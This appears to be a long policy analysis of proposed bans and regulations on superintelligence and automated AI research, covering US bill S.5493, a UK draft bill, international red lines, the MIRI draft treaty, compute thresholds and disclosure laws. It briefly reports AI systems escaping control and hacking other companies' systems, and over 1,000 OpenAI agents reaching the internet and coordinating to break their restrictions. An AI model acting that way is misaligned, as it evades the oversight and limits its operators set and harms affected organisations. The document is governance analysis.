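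The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a substantial risk and go ahead without a good reason. A company that honestly believed the model it trained would be harmless might have a defence if the model turned out to be able to automate research, but that defence would be much weaker if the company's own staff had forecast this ability. That gives developers a reason not to make such forecasts, or at least not to write them down.

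Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, companies could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of experts would give the department scientific advice. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction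 of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence.

Some employees of leading AI companies, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, endorsed the bill. Others who share the sponsors' worries did not endorse it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that a more measured approach was necessary.

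### The traits and today's models

A leading model of late 2026 would probably not count as superintelligence under the "exceeds" wording, or at least its developer could dispute the point for years. The prohibition could more easily cover the model through the precursor traits, because having any one of them is enough to qualify.

The evidence is most direct for hacking. According to the sponsors' press release, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. A prosecutor would not need a laboratory test to show that those AI systems had the trait.

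Whether a prohibition on automating research covers a system depends more on how a court reads the wording. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI governance think tank GovAI, cites Anthropic's report that AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. That share falls well short if automating "the process" of research means automating all of it, but Anthropic's systems already qualify if automating a substantial part is enough.

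"Greatly accelerate" is an alternative test. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is relevant to it, but the estimate is for a whole company, while the bill applies to a particular system. If four models and several thousand employees produced the acceleration together, a prosecutor would still have to show how much of it any one model could produce.

The terms "deception" and "self-modification" are far too broad as reported. A poker program that bluffs deceives its opponents. An email filter that retrains itself every night on the messages its owner deletes modifies its own functions. An AI agent that rewrites its own instructions does so in a fuller sense, and a system that redesigned its own network without being asked would be alarming. The drafters presumably meant the last of these, but nothing in the press accounts of the clause separates it from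 the others. A court might exempt the harmless systems by holding that their kind of deception could not lead to superintelligence, but the judge would then need a theory of how superintelligence might arise.

The sponsors point out that people have recently used AI to create new viruses, and infer that it could help develop bioweapons. The press release does not name the system involved. A specialised genome-design program could help create viruses without a general chatbot having the same ability, so the evidence does not show whether any particular frontier model has the trait.

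The sponsors also cite an incident at OpenAI that came to light in July as evidence that developers are losing control. More than 1,000 AI agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the restrictions on them, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. That is alarming, but it would support a charge of subverting shutdown only if the agents had resisted an order to shut down, which is different from getting around a restriction.

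### Reason's criticism and the sponsors' position

Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. He based this on the sponsors' statement in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". He conceded that people could argue about whether doubling the speed of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but thought "automate" was not open to the same dispute. It is slightly open to dispute, for the reason given above, but he is clearly right about hacking.

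His broader complaint is that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That is true, but a ban on something irreversible has to work this way, and any licensing scheme that tests models before release also judges them by what they could do. The "could lead to" wording is harder to defend because it makes a system illegal for what some later system might do, and it sets no minimum likelihood.

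Casar gave a partial answer when he introduced the bill, two months before the article. He said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke with enthusiasm about medical breakthroughs. The department's duty to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities also suggests that the sponsors expect companies to repair some forbidden models instead of destroying them. And the sponsors may not regard a ban on current models as a mistake. In September Casar said that AI models had already become too powerful to control properly and that Congress should ban such systems "immediately".

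If that is the intention, the parts of the bill fit together badly. The pause and the charters make sense only if companies will build large models again under federal rules. But if nearly every large model has a precursor trait, the permanent ban covers nearly all of them, and the department has almost nothing to charter. To get a charter, companies would have to build large models that cannot hack, deceive or speed up AI research. Removing the ability to hack and to speed up AI research would also remove much of a model's programming skill, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

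The drafters could fix this and keep the ban. They could set a threshold for each trait, so that a model would have to be able to hack into well-defended systems, for example, before it became illegal. Or they could forbid the trait only where the model can use it without human direction. Either change would require someone to measure the trait, so the ban would depend on the kind of model testing that its supporters often distrust.

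### A narrower bill on recursive self-improvement

Casar has since proposed a smaller bill. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might even attract Republican support. He described a rule that would hold until people had better control of the situation, which is closer to a pause than to the permanent ban in S.5493. That bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will need a new bill anyway.

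When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to S.5493. But as Reason observes, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The nearest substitute is the trait of automating or greatly accelerating research, which covers much more than recursive self-improvement. A narrower bill would need its own definition, which drafters could base on several existing ones.

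In its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI systems. It notes that people often reserve "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, in which the process needs no human intervention. A ban that used this narrower definition would not cover present work, because people at the companies still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. But a company could try to stay legal by employing one person to approve whatever the system proposed. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the process did not need that person.

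Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, define a related threshold by speed. "Dramatically accelerated progress" means that capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that the automation of research plausibly explains the change. In early November, the company said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that she thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but was expressing her own view.

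A speed test would catch a company that kept a person in the loop only for show, but it would be close to unworkable as criminal law. The evidence depends on confidential company data and arrives months after the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that even after an investigation with deep access to Anthropic, METR's estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If the legal limit were twice the earlier rate, the company's managers could not find out whether it was comfortably within the law or far outside it.

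A third definition comes from Britain, in the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. The bill forbids work aimed at having AI systems carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". A system acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage.

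Suppose a laboratory's AI agents plan a month of experiments, and a manager signs the plan on the first day. On the tenth day the agents abandon the plan, design a new training method and start testing it. The laboratory would probably stay outside AISI's description of full automation, because a person was involved throughout. But under ControlAI's wording it would be in violation from the tenth day, because nobody approved the new method before the agents started on it. The manager can know about the violation at the time, and an inspector can check whether the approval came first.

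That makes ControlAI's wording the most usable of the three for a criminal statute. Its weak points are the word "material" and the quality of the approvals. Someone who signs fifty plans in an afternoon technically complies with the rule without overseeing much. A drafter could require approvers to record their reasons, or could limit the number of approvals per day, but the rule would then begin to resemble ordinary regulation.

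### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced ControlAI's bill in Parliament in September 2026. The draft that ControlAI published before then defines a superintelligent system as one that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare the system to human intelligence.

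Defining superintelligence by the ability to defeat the state avoids the argument over which tasks to count and which people to compare with. A system that makes brilliant discoveries or writes better novels than anyone alive would be legal if it could not defeat the state. A narrow program that could only disable police and military communications might count as superintelligence, although few people would call it that. This may not be a serious fault in a law about national security. It would still be difficult to prove that a system meets the definition, because the institutions it might defeat will not agree to be tested against it.

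The draft sorts precursors to full superintelligence into three groups. Computing power is a precursor *resource*, which suppliers would have to monitor. Precursor *skills* are abilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft names four: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring financial resources, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for example by filtering training data. Automated AI research is a precursor *accelerant*, and the draft bans it outright.

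The skills count only if a system can exercise them "independently", with too little human involvement to amount to meaningful direction. A model that helps a security engineer find a flaw step by step would not have the cyberattack skill, while a model that breaks into a network after a one-line instruction would. The human manipulation skill is also much narrower than the American bill's trait of deceiving humans. It covers only persuading people to do things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, which excludes the poker program.

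S.5493 would ban systems that have a certain trait, including many that already exist. ControlAI's draft bill would allow existing models unless they amount to superintelligence, but it tries to prevent *material improvement* in the four skills. An improvement is material if a qualified expert would consider it a meaningful increase. In effect, the draft would freeze those skills at about their present level.

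Such a freeze would restrict some ordinary business. The financial skill is the ability to independently obtain enough assets or revenue to acquire infrastructure, services or staff. A fund that improved a self-learning trading program might fall within that definition. The draft would limit this effect by requiring the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk. It would also require the Home Secretary to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduces a specific danger, and to review that explanation at least every six months.

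ControlAI's draft, like the American bill, covers reckless as well as intentional development. It presumes that a substantial risk existed if someone's work has materially improved a precursor skill. The court must consider any extra precautions the developer took, but only those designed to prevent superintelligence, not to manage it afterwards, so a company could not defend itself by showing that it had kept the system in a secure, well-guarded building. The maximum penalty for either developing superintelligence or automating AI research is life imprisonment.

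Because abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, the draft would also require the Home Secretary to set up a scheme for reporting accidents. A developer who had taken the prescribed measures could then disclose an unintended result with less fear of prosecution. Under a capability ban, a company may discover its offence only by testing the finished model, so without such protection the safest legal advice might be not to test.

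In a Lords exchange on 16 July 2026, before Sobel's bill appeared, the government spoke of AI's potential for science, productivity and living standards, as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It said it was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill" and relying on AISI to track what models can do. A government with those priorities has little reason to make time for a ban.

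The bill would need that time. It is a private member's bill, which an MP brings without the government, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The Commons scheduled its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November 2026. On Fridays set aside for such bills, MPs usually get through only the first few on the list, and a single objection can stop any of the others from going forward without a debate.

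### Red lines for an international agreement

International proposals have to be short enough for governments with different legal systems to accept. The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, agreed on five red lines:

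- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
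- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The red lines in the Beijing statement overlap heavily with the American precursor traits but are qualified more carefully. S.5493 lists deceiving humans as a trait, while the Beijing statement covers deceiving the people responsible for oversight about the dangers they are trying to detect. Its line on hacking covers only autonomous attacks that cause serious harm. The weakest word is "unduly", in the line on increasing influence, because a system that wins customers for its owner also increases somebody's influence.

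Most of the red lines on the Beijing list concern what a system is able to do, but the line on power concerns what it does. At a later meeting in Shanghai, in July 2025, the group said that red lines should consider both a system's capability and its propensity, meaning how likely it is to use that capability. Including propensity would allow a model that could deceive its operators but reliably does not. It would also make the line easier to cross by accident, because a thief or a careless customer can retrain a model and change its propensities in ways its developer never tested.

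More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It called for an international agreement on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. It gave examples of possible red lines but did not commit its signatories to a list.

Leaving the list open probably made the call easier to sign. People who cared about autonomous weapons could join people who cared about superintelligence without settling whether to ban a capability or a use. But governments then had only fifteen months to settle it, and at least one of the governments whose participation matters most was unwilling. In September 2026, a year after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described superintelligence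 as a race the United States was winning. In the same week, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, was still calling for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". With only weeks of 2026 left, the deadline was almost certain to pass without the agreement the Global Call had asked for.

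## How a ban on research itself would work

Most proposed bans on building dangerous AI rely on a compute threshold, and a fixed threshold weakens as researchers learn to train models more cheaply. Suppose that a capability takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today and that the requirement falls threefold each year. In two years a developer could reach it with 10²⁵ FLOP, so a cap of 10²⁵ would by then permit a model that it once ruled out. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a cap of C permits after t years what once took

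C × gᵗ FLOP

A government could lower the cap every year to keep pace, in this example to 3.3 × 10²⁴ and then to 1.1 × 10²⁴, but it would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including the ones in people's homes. The alternative is to restrict research so that the methods stop improving. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty they wrote for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, though they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

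Their case rests on sudden advances as well as steady progress. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold by itself, equal to roughly two years of average progress. Another jump like that could make a compute threshold ineffective with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach other than deep learning that hardly needs specialised chips.

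### How fast a threshold erodes

The threefold figure comes from a statistical analysis of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the analysis found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, falling by a factor of 2.7 a year. The uncertainty range for that factor is about 1.8 to 6.3, close to the 2 to 6 given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

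That analysis covers only *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage of training. It omits *post-training*, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho includes both stages and guesses that the requirement falls about tenfold a year. Ho gives an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50, and acknowledges that the guess could easily change.

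Other estimates fall on both sides of Ho's tenfold guess. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate directly from pairs of models and gets values from 2 to 400, with a median near 10, but calls its method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by averaging trends at several levels of capability, with subjective weights. *Efficiency vs Capability* (October 2026) collects four estimates, most of them near 3, but they measure pre-training, image recognition or the price of running a finished model. Ho's guess is the best available for a cap on all training, although a wide range of other values is plausible.

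| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After two years, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP permits what once took | Time until a 10²⁵ FLOP capability needs only a year on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 years |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁷ | 1.3 years |
| 50-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 9 months |

The largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored is 16 H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia. Running at half their top speed, they could perform about 5 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) in a year. At Ho's rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would be within their reach in about sixteen months.

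These projections assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate under a cap, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. According to Ho's account of the experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continues to 10²³ FLOP, it would need over 20,000 times less. So a good part of the measured progress may come from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, and a cap that keeps training runs small would prevent that part. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further, with a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If the model is right, a cap on compute would also slow the improvements in methods that weaken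 the cap, and a research ban would add less than MIRI expects.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a good reply, which is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. The 20,000-fold figure is also shaky, because it is extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP.

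### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft has fifteen articles. Any state could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council. They would at first be its only members, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 adds that they may remain so. Both would have to consent to every decision. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints, would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

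Members promise in Article I of the draft not to develop or deploy superintelligence and not to permit work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then need to prove only how much compute the developer used.

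Article IV sets the training limits.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data beforehand, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

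These limits are low. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four ban training at a set level of compute. MIRI's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, another is 10²⁵, and the other two are 10²⁷. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have been illegal under the MIRI draft. In that draft, Scher and colleagues use compute only as a stand-in for what models can do. They chose a low number to leave room for methods to improve, and they describe all their numbers as guesses.

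Articles V to VII govern chips. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and sellers would normally have to refuse customers in countries outside the agreement. The Council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

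The size limit is based only on processing speed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether a developer could avoid the limit by splitting a large training run across many small clusters, and recommends that registration rules also take a cluster's memory into account.

Articles VIII and IX restrict research, and Articles X and XI cover suspected violations. Members would share intelligence, offer asylum to whistleblowers, and answer questions about possible violations within five days. A member could also ask for a *challenge inspection*, which gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so either China or the United States could block one on its own territory. Each country would still have its own intelligence agencies, and the proposal relies on them for much of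 the checking.

Article XII allows members to act against anyone who is credibly trying to build superintelligence, even in countries that have not joined. Members should try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first, except in an emergency. As a last resort they could sabotage or bomb data centres, and other members agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Similar treaties leave this threat unspoken, but the drafters believe that stating it makes it a better deterrent and harder to misuse.

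The remaining articles cover how the agreement could change and how a country could leave it. The technical body would test newly trained models to see whether the limits still work, and a conference would review the agreement every three years, but only the Council could amend it. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The other members could still attack it if it later pursued superintelligence.

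Much AI would remain legal. People could keep using the models that existed when the agreement began, and anyone could train small ones. The draft encourages work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The technical body could allow a medical or self-driving system to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

### The restricted research

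Article VIII lists four kinds of restricted research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods of training across scattered computers that would let developers avoid monitored facilities
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would sort this work into two classes. Scientists could continue *controlled* research if they let the division review it. Member states would have to prohibit *banned* research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it.

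If the Director-General thought that delay posed a security risk, a change to what the ban covers would take effect at once and last thirty days, after which the Council would have to approve it. Speed makes sense because a new method can spread in an afternoon. But an experiment that was legal when a student started it on Monday could be a crime by Wednesday, and each country would have to decide how to treat people who had not heard about the change.

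The text also leaves unclear whether it covers methods that improve a finished model without retraining it, such as better prompts or letting the model work on a problem for longer. None of the four listed categories mentions them, but the authors' commentary calls for a ban on better algorithms for running models as well as for training them. They have reason to worry about gains made after training. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", partly because training compute does not reflect what a model gains from working on a problem for longer.

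### Separating safety research from capability research

The draft restricts research based on its likely effect on capabilities, regardless of the researcher's purpose. Article VIII has no general exemption for safety research, but the technical body can exempt safety evaluations from the training limits.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard the separation can be. People rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop the technique because they wanted AI to do what people intend. In 2022 OpenAI reported that human raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. The same work made models better behaved and much more useful, and it led directly to ChatGPT. A Research Controls division that applied Article VIII strictly would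 probably have restricted this work.

Testing is easier to separate from banned research, because measuring whether a model can write a computer virus does not change the model. Research into how networks work internally falls in between. An engineer who learns why a model makes a mistake can use that knowledge to make the model more honest or just more capable. Whoever drew the line would have to predict which use would matter more before the researchers had any results.

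The compute limits would affect safety work too. According to *Hardware-Level Governance*, fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% is 10²³ FLOP, which is the draft's limit on further training. A safety team could therefore fine-tune most models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or less. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, 1% would be ten times the limit.

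Even within the limit, any run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. A safety method invented after the technical body drew up the list would not be on it. The inventor could try the method on a small model and ask the body to add it, but the body would be approving it without knowing its effect on larger models.

The biggest loss from a ban would be the chance to study more capable models. Some failures may appear only in systems smarter than today's, and a safety method that works on a current model might not work on its successor. Scher and colleagues would answer that building the successor is the danger they want to avoid. They also reject the hope that early human-level AI could solve the safety problem, since such systems might be untrustworthy or not clever enough. How much a ban would hinder safety research depends on how much researchers can learn from existing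 models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so researchers would at least have plenty to study.

### Noticing a small experiment

A ban on research is much harder to police than a ban on large training runs. The comparison of transformers with LSTMs used runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 at half its top speed can finish in about seventeen minutes, so chip inspectors would not notice them. Under the MIRI draft, a student who did such a run to test a promising new design would not break the training rules but might well break the research ban.

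The approved list gives inspectors a second chance to detect banned research. A method that works in a small experiment has little value until somebody uses it in a larger run, and inspectors would read the code for runs above 10²² FLOP and see the unfamiliar technique. This check fails if the new method is so efficient that a dangerous model needs less than 10²² FLOP, or if the developer uses it outside the monitored facilities.

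Otherwise the draft depends on watching people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress at the frontier. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted work, track their employment, and place auditors in organizations that might be tempted to continue the work. A government that tried to recruit a few dozen famous researchers for a secret project would have trouble hiding their absence.

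A less famous group would be harder to spot. The authors estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They admit that a project on an unconventional kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's "weak points" and described the proposed methods as a "kitchen sink approach".

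The methods are also intrusive. The authors acknowledge that a government could abuse its power to track researchers and monitor computing, but they think superintelligence controlled by a few company executives would threaten freedom more. They may be right, but this supports a ban only if the ban prevents that outcome. A weakly verified ban could leave the world with both surveillance and superintelligence.

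Automation is a more serious problem, because it removes the human researchers whom inspectors would watch. Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft, warns in a later paper, *The Closing Window*, that restrictions aimed at people would be "far less effective" once AI systems could do the research. The draft lets people go on running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic's AI was completing 26% of research and development, which casts doubt on that assessment.

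If the agreement took effect now, a company could ask one of its existing models to invent a more efficient training algorithm. On the chips, this would look much like any other customer's request. Even inspectors who could tell training from ordinary use would need to know what the model was working on, which Scher and colleagues admit could be more expensive or even impossible. The company also couldn't reassure other countries by deleting the model because, as Barnett points out, nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. When Scher and colleagues published the draft agreement, they believed it would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately. More than a year later, it would need at least a new rule on which existing models people may run for that claim to hold.

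### Free speech and the right to publish

In the United States, a research ban would also have to survive the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially hostile to *prior restraint*, an order or licensing rule that blocks speech before it is published. Scher and colleagues look for a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Lawyers call information about the design of nuclear weapons "born secret" because that law makes it secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works privately and has never seen a government document.

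The government went to court to enforce the born-secret rule in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. After a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, the government dropped the case. No higher court ever decided whether the rule is constitutional.

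The case offers only weak support for a ban on AI papers. The judge ruled on one article about one weapon, under a statute Congress had written for that subject. A paper on a more efficient training method might help someone build a dangerous system years later, but it would also help people build translation software and medical tools. The government would find it much harder to show that publishing it would cause direct and irreparable harm.

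Source code raises a similar issue. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an arms-export licence. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999, holding that code written for people to read was a form of expression and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. The court later withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The decision is therefore not binding, as Scher notes. But in 2000 another federal appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that ruling stands.

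The objection to official discretion would apply strongly to the MIRI draft. Its Research Controls division could redefine what scientists may publish, and the draft gives scientists no right to appeal to a court. China could also veto a decision to let Americans publish something. Signing a treaty would not remove the problem. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four of the nine Supreme Court justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from constitutional limits, a principle lawyers generally accept.

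A ban on running an experiment is easier to defend than a ban on publishing its results. Governments already forbid people to handle plutonium without a licence or to test drugs on patients without their consent, even when the only aim is knowledge. Training a model is also conduct, and American courts give the government more room to regulate conduct when its reasons have nothing to do with suppressing ideas. A cap on large training runs easily meets that condition, because a large model can be dangerous in itself. The student's seventeen-minute experiment produces nothing dangerous except what the student learns, so a court might conclude that the government was really trying to suppress the idea.

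Conditions on funding are legally the safest of the three. A government that pays for research can choose what to pay for, and scientists remain free to do the work with other money. In 2014, for example, the United States paused federal funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, but it did not outlaw them. The government may not, however, use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded project. A larger weakness is that the leading AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so a funding condition would mostly stop university researchers, who depend on federal grants and have the fewest chips.

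The draft's commentary suggests that countries start by restricting the publication and funding of research. In the United States, restrictions on publication would be the hardest to defend in court, and restrictions on funding would barely affect frontier research. A government that wanted to stay within the law could ban large training runs, try to ban the most dangerous small experiments, and still allow papers to be published. Anyone who discovered a better method through theoretical work, or in a country outside the agreement, could then legally publish it in the United States for everyone else to use.

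## How regulation without prohibitions works

Regulation avoids many of these constitutional problems because it does not restrict papers or small experiments. It applies to the few companies that train the largest models, and their duties range from publishing a document to obtaining an official's permission.

| Instrument | What the developer submits | Who judges it | What officials or courts can order | Stage |
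|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Safety plans, reports on new models, notices of incidents | The developer | Fines for missing or false reports | At release and after incidents |
| Required risk assessment | A regular account of dangers and safeguards | The developer, against criteria in the law | A proper assessment | At intervals, sometimes including internal use |
| Outside testing | Access to models, records and staff | An independent evaluator | Further tests, and sometimes corrections | Before release or at intervals |
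| Duty of care with liability | Evidence of reasonable precautions | A court | Compensation or an injunction | Mostly after harm |
| Permission that can be refused | Test results or an application | An agency, subject to the courts | Delay, refusal, suspension or withdrawal | Any stage the law names |

Most laws combine two or three of these instruments. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress had passed none by early December 2026. The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a draft in June, never became a formal bill. In July they introduced a shorter version in the House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has been in committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January, but it is the most detailed federal plan so far for regulating frontier AI without banning any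 of it.

### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the template for the other American laws. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it, and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. The law defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

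California can fine a company that publishes nothing, makes false statements or breaks its own framework, but it cannot reject a framework for being too weak. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a bare document that describes its precautions only in general terms.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that clause out before she signed the Act in December. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found a wider pattern in which the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that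 mirror existing industry practice became law.

The FRONTIER Act copies much of SB 53, but it would also let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and require it to review them every year. Under those requirements, a framework as thin as xAI's could be illegal.

### Required risk assessments

A risk assessment applies a framework's procedure to the models a company actually has. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal published in June, would require an assessment at least every six months. The developer would describe what its models can do in the four risk areas that Amodei listed the same month, what safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. The developer would also have to publish enough of its reasoning for an outsider to reach a similar conclusion.

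Anthropic's proposal covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would therefore cover a company that spends $2 billion a year of investors' money on training and sells nothing. The same company would escape the heavier duties in SB 53, which depend on revenue, and most of the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to companies with both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. This gap is serious because a company with nothing to sell has a strong reason to use its best models for research.

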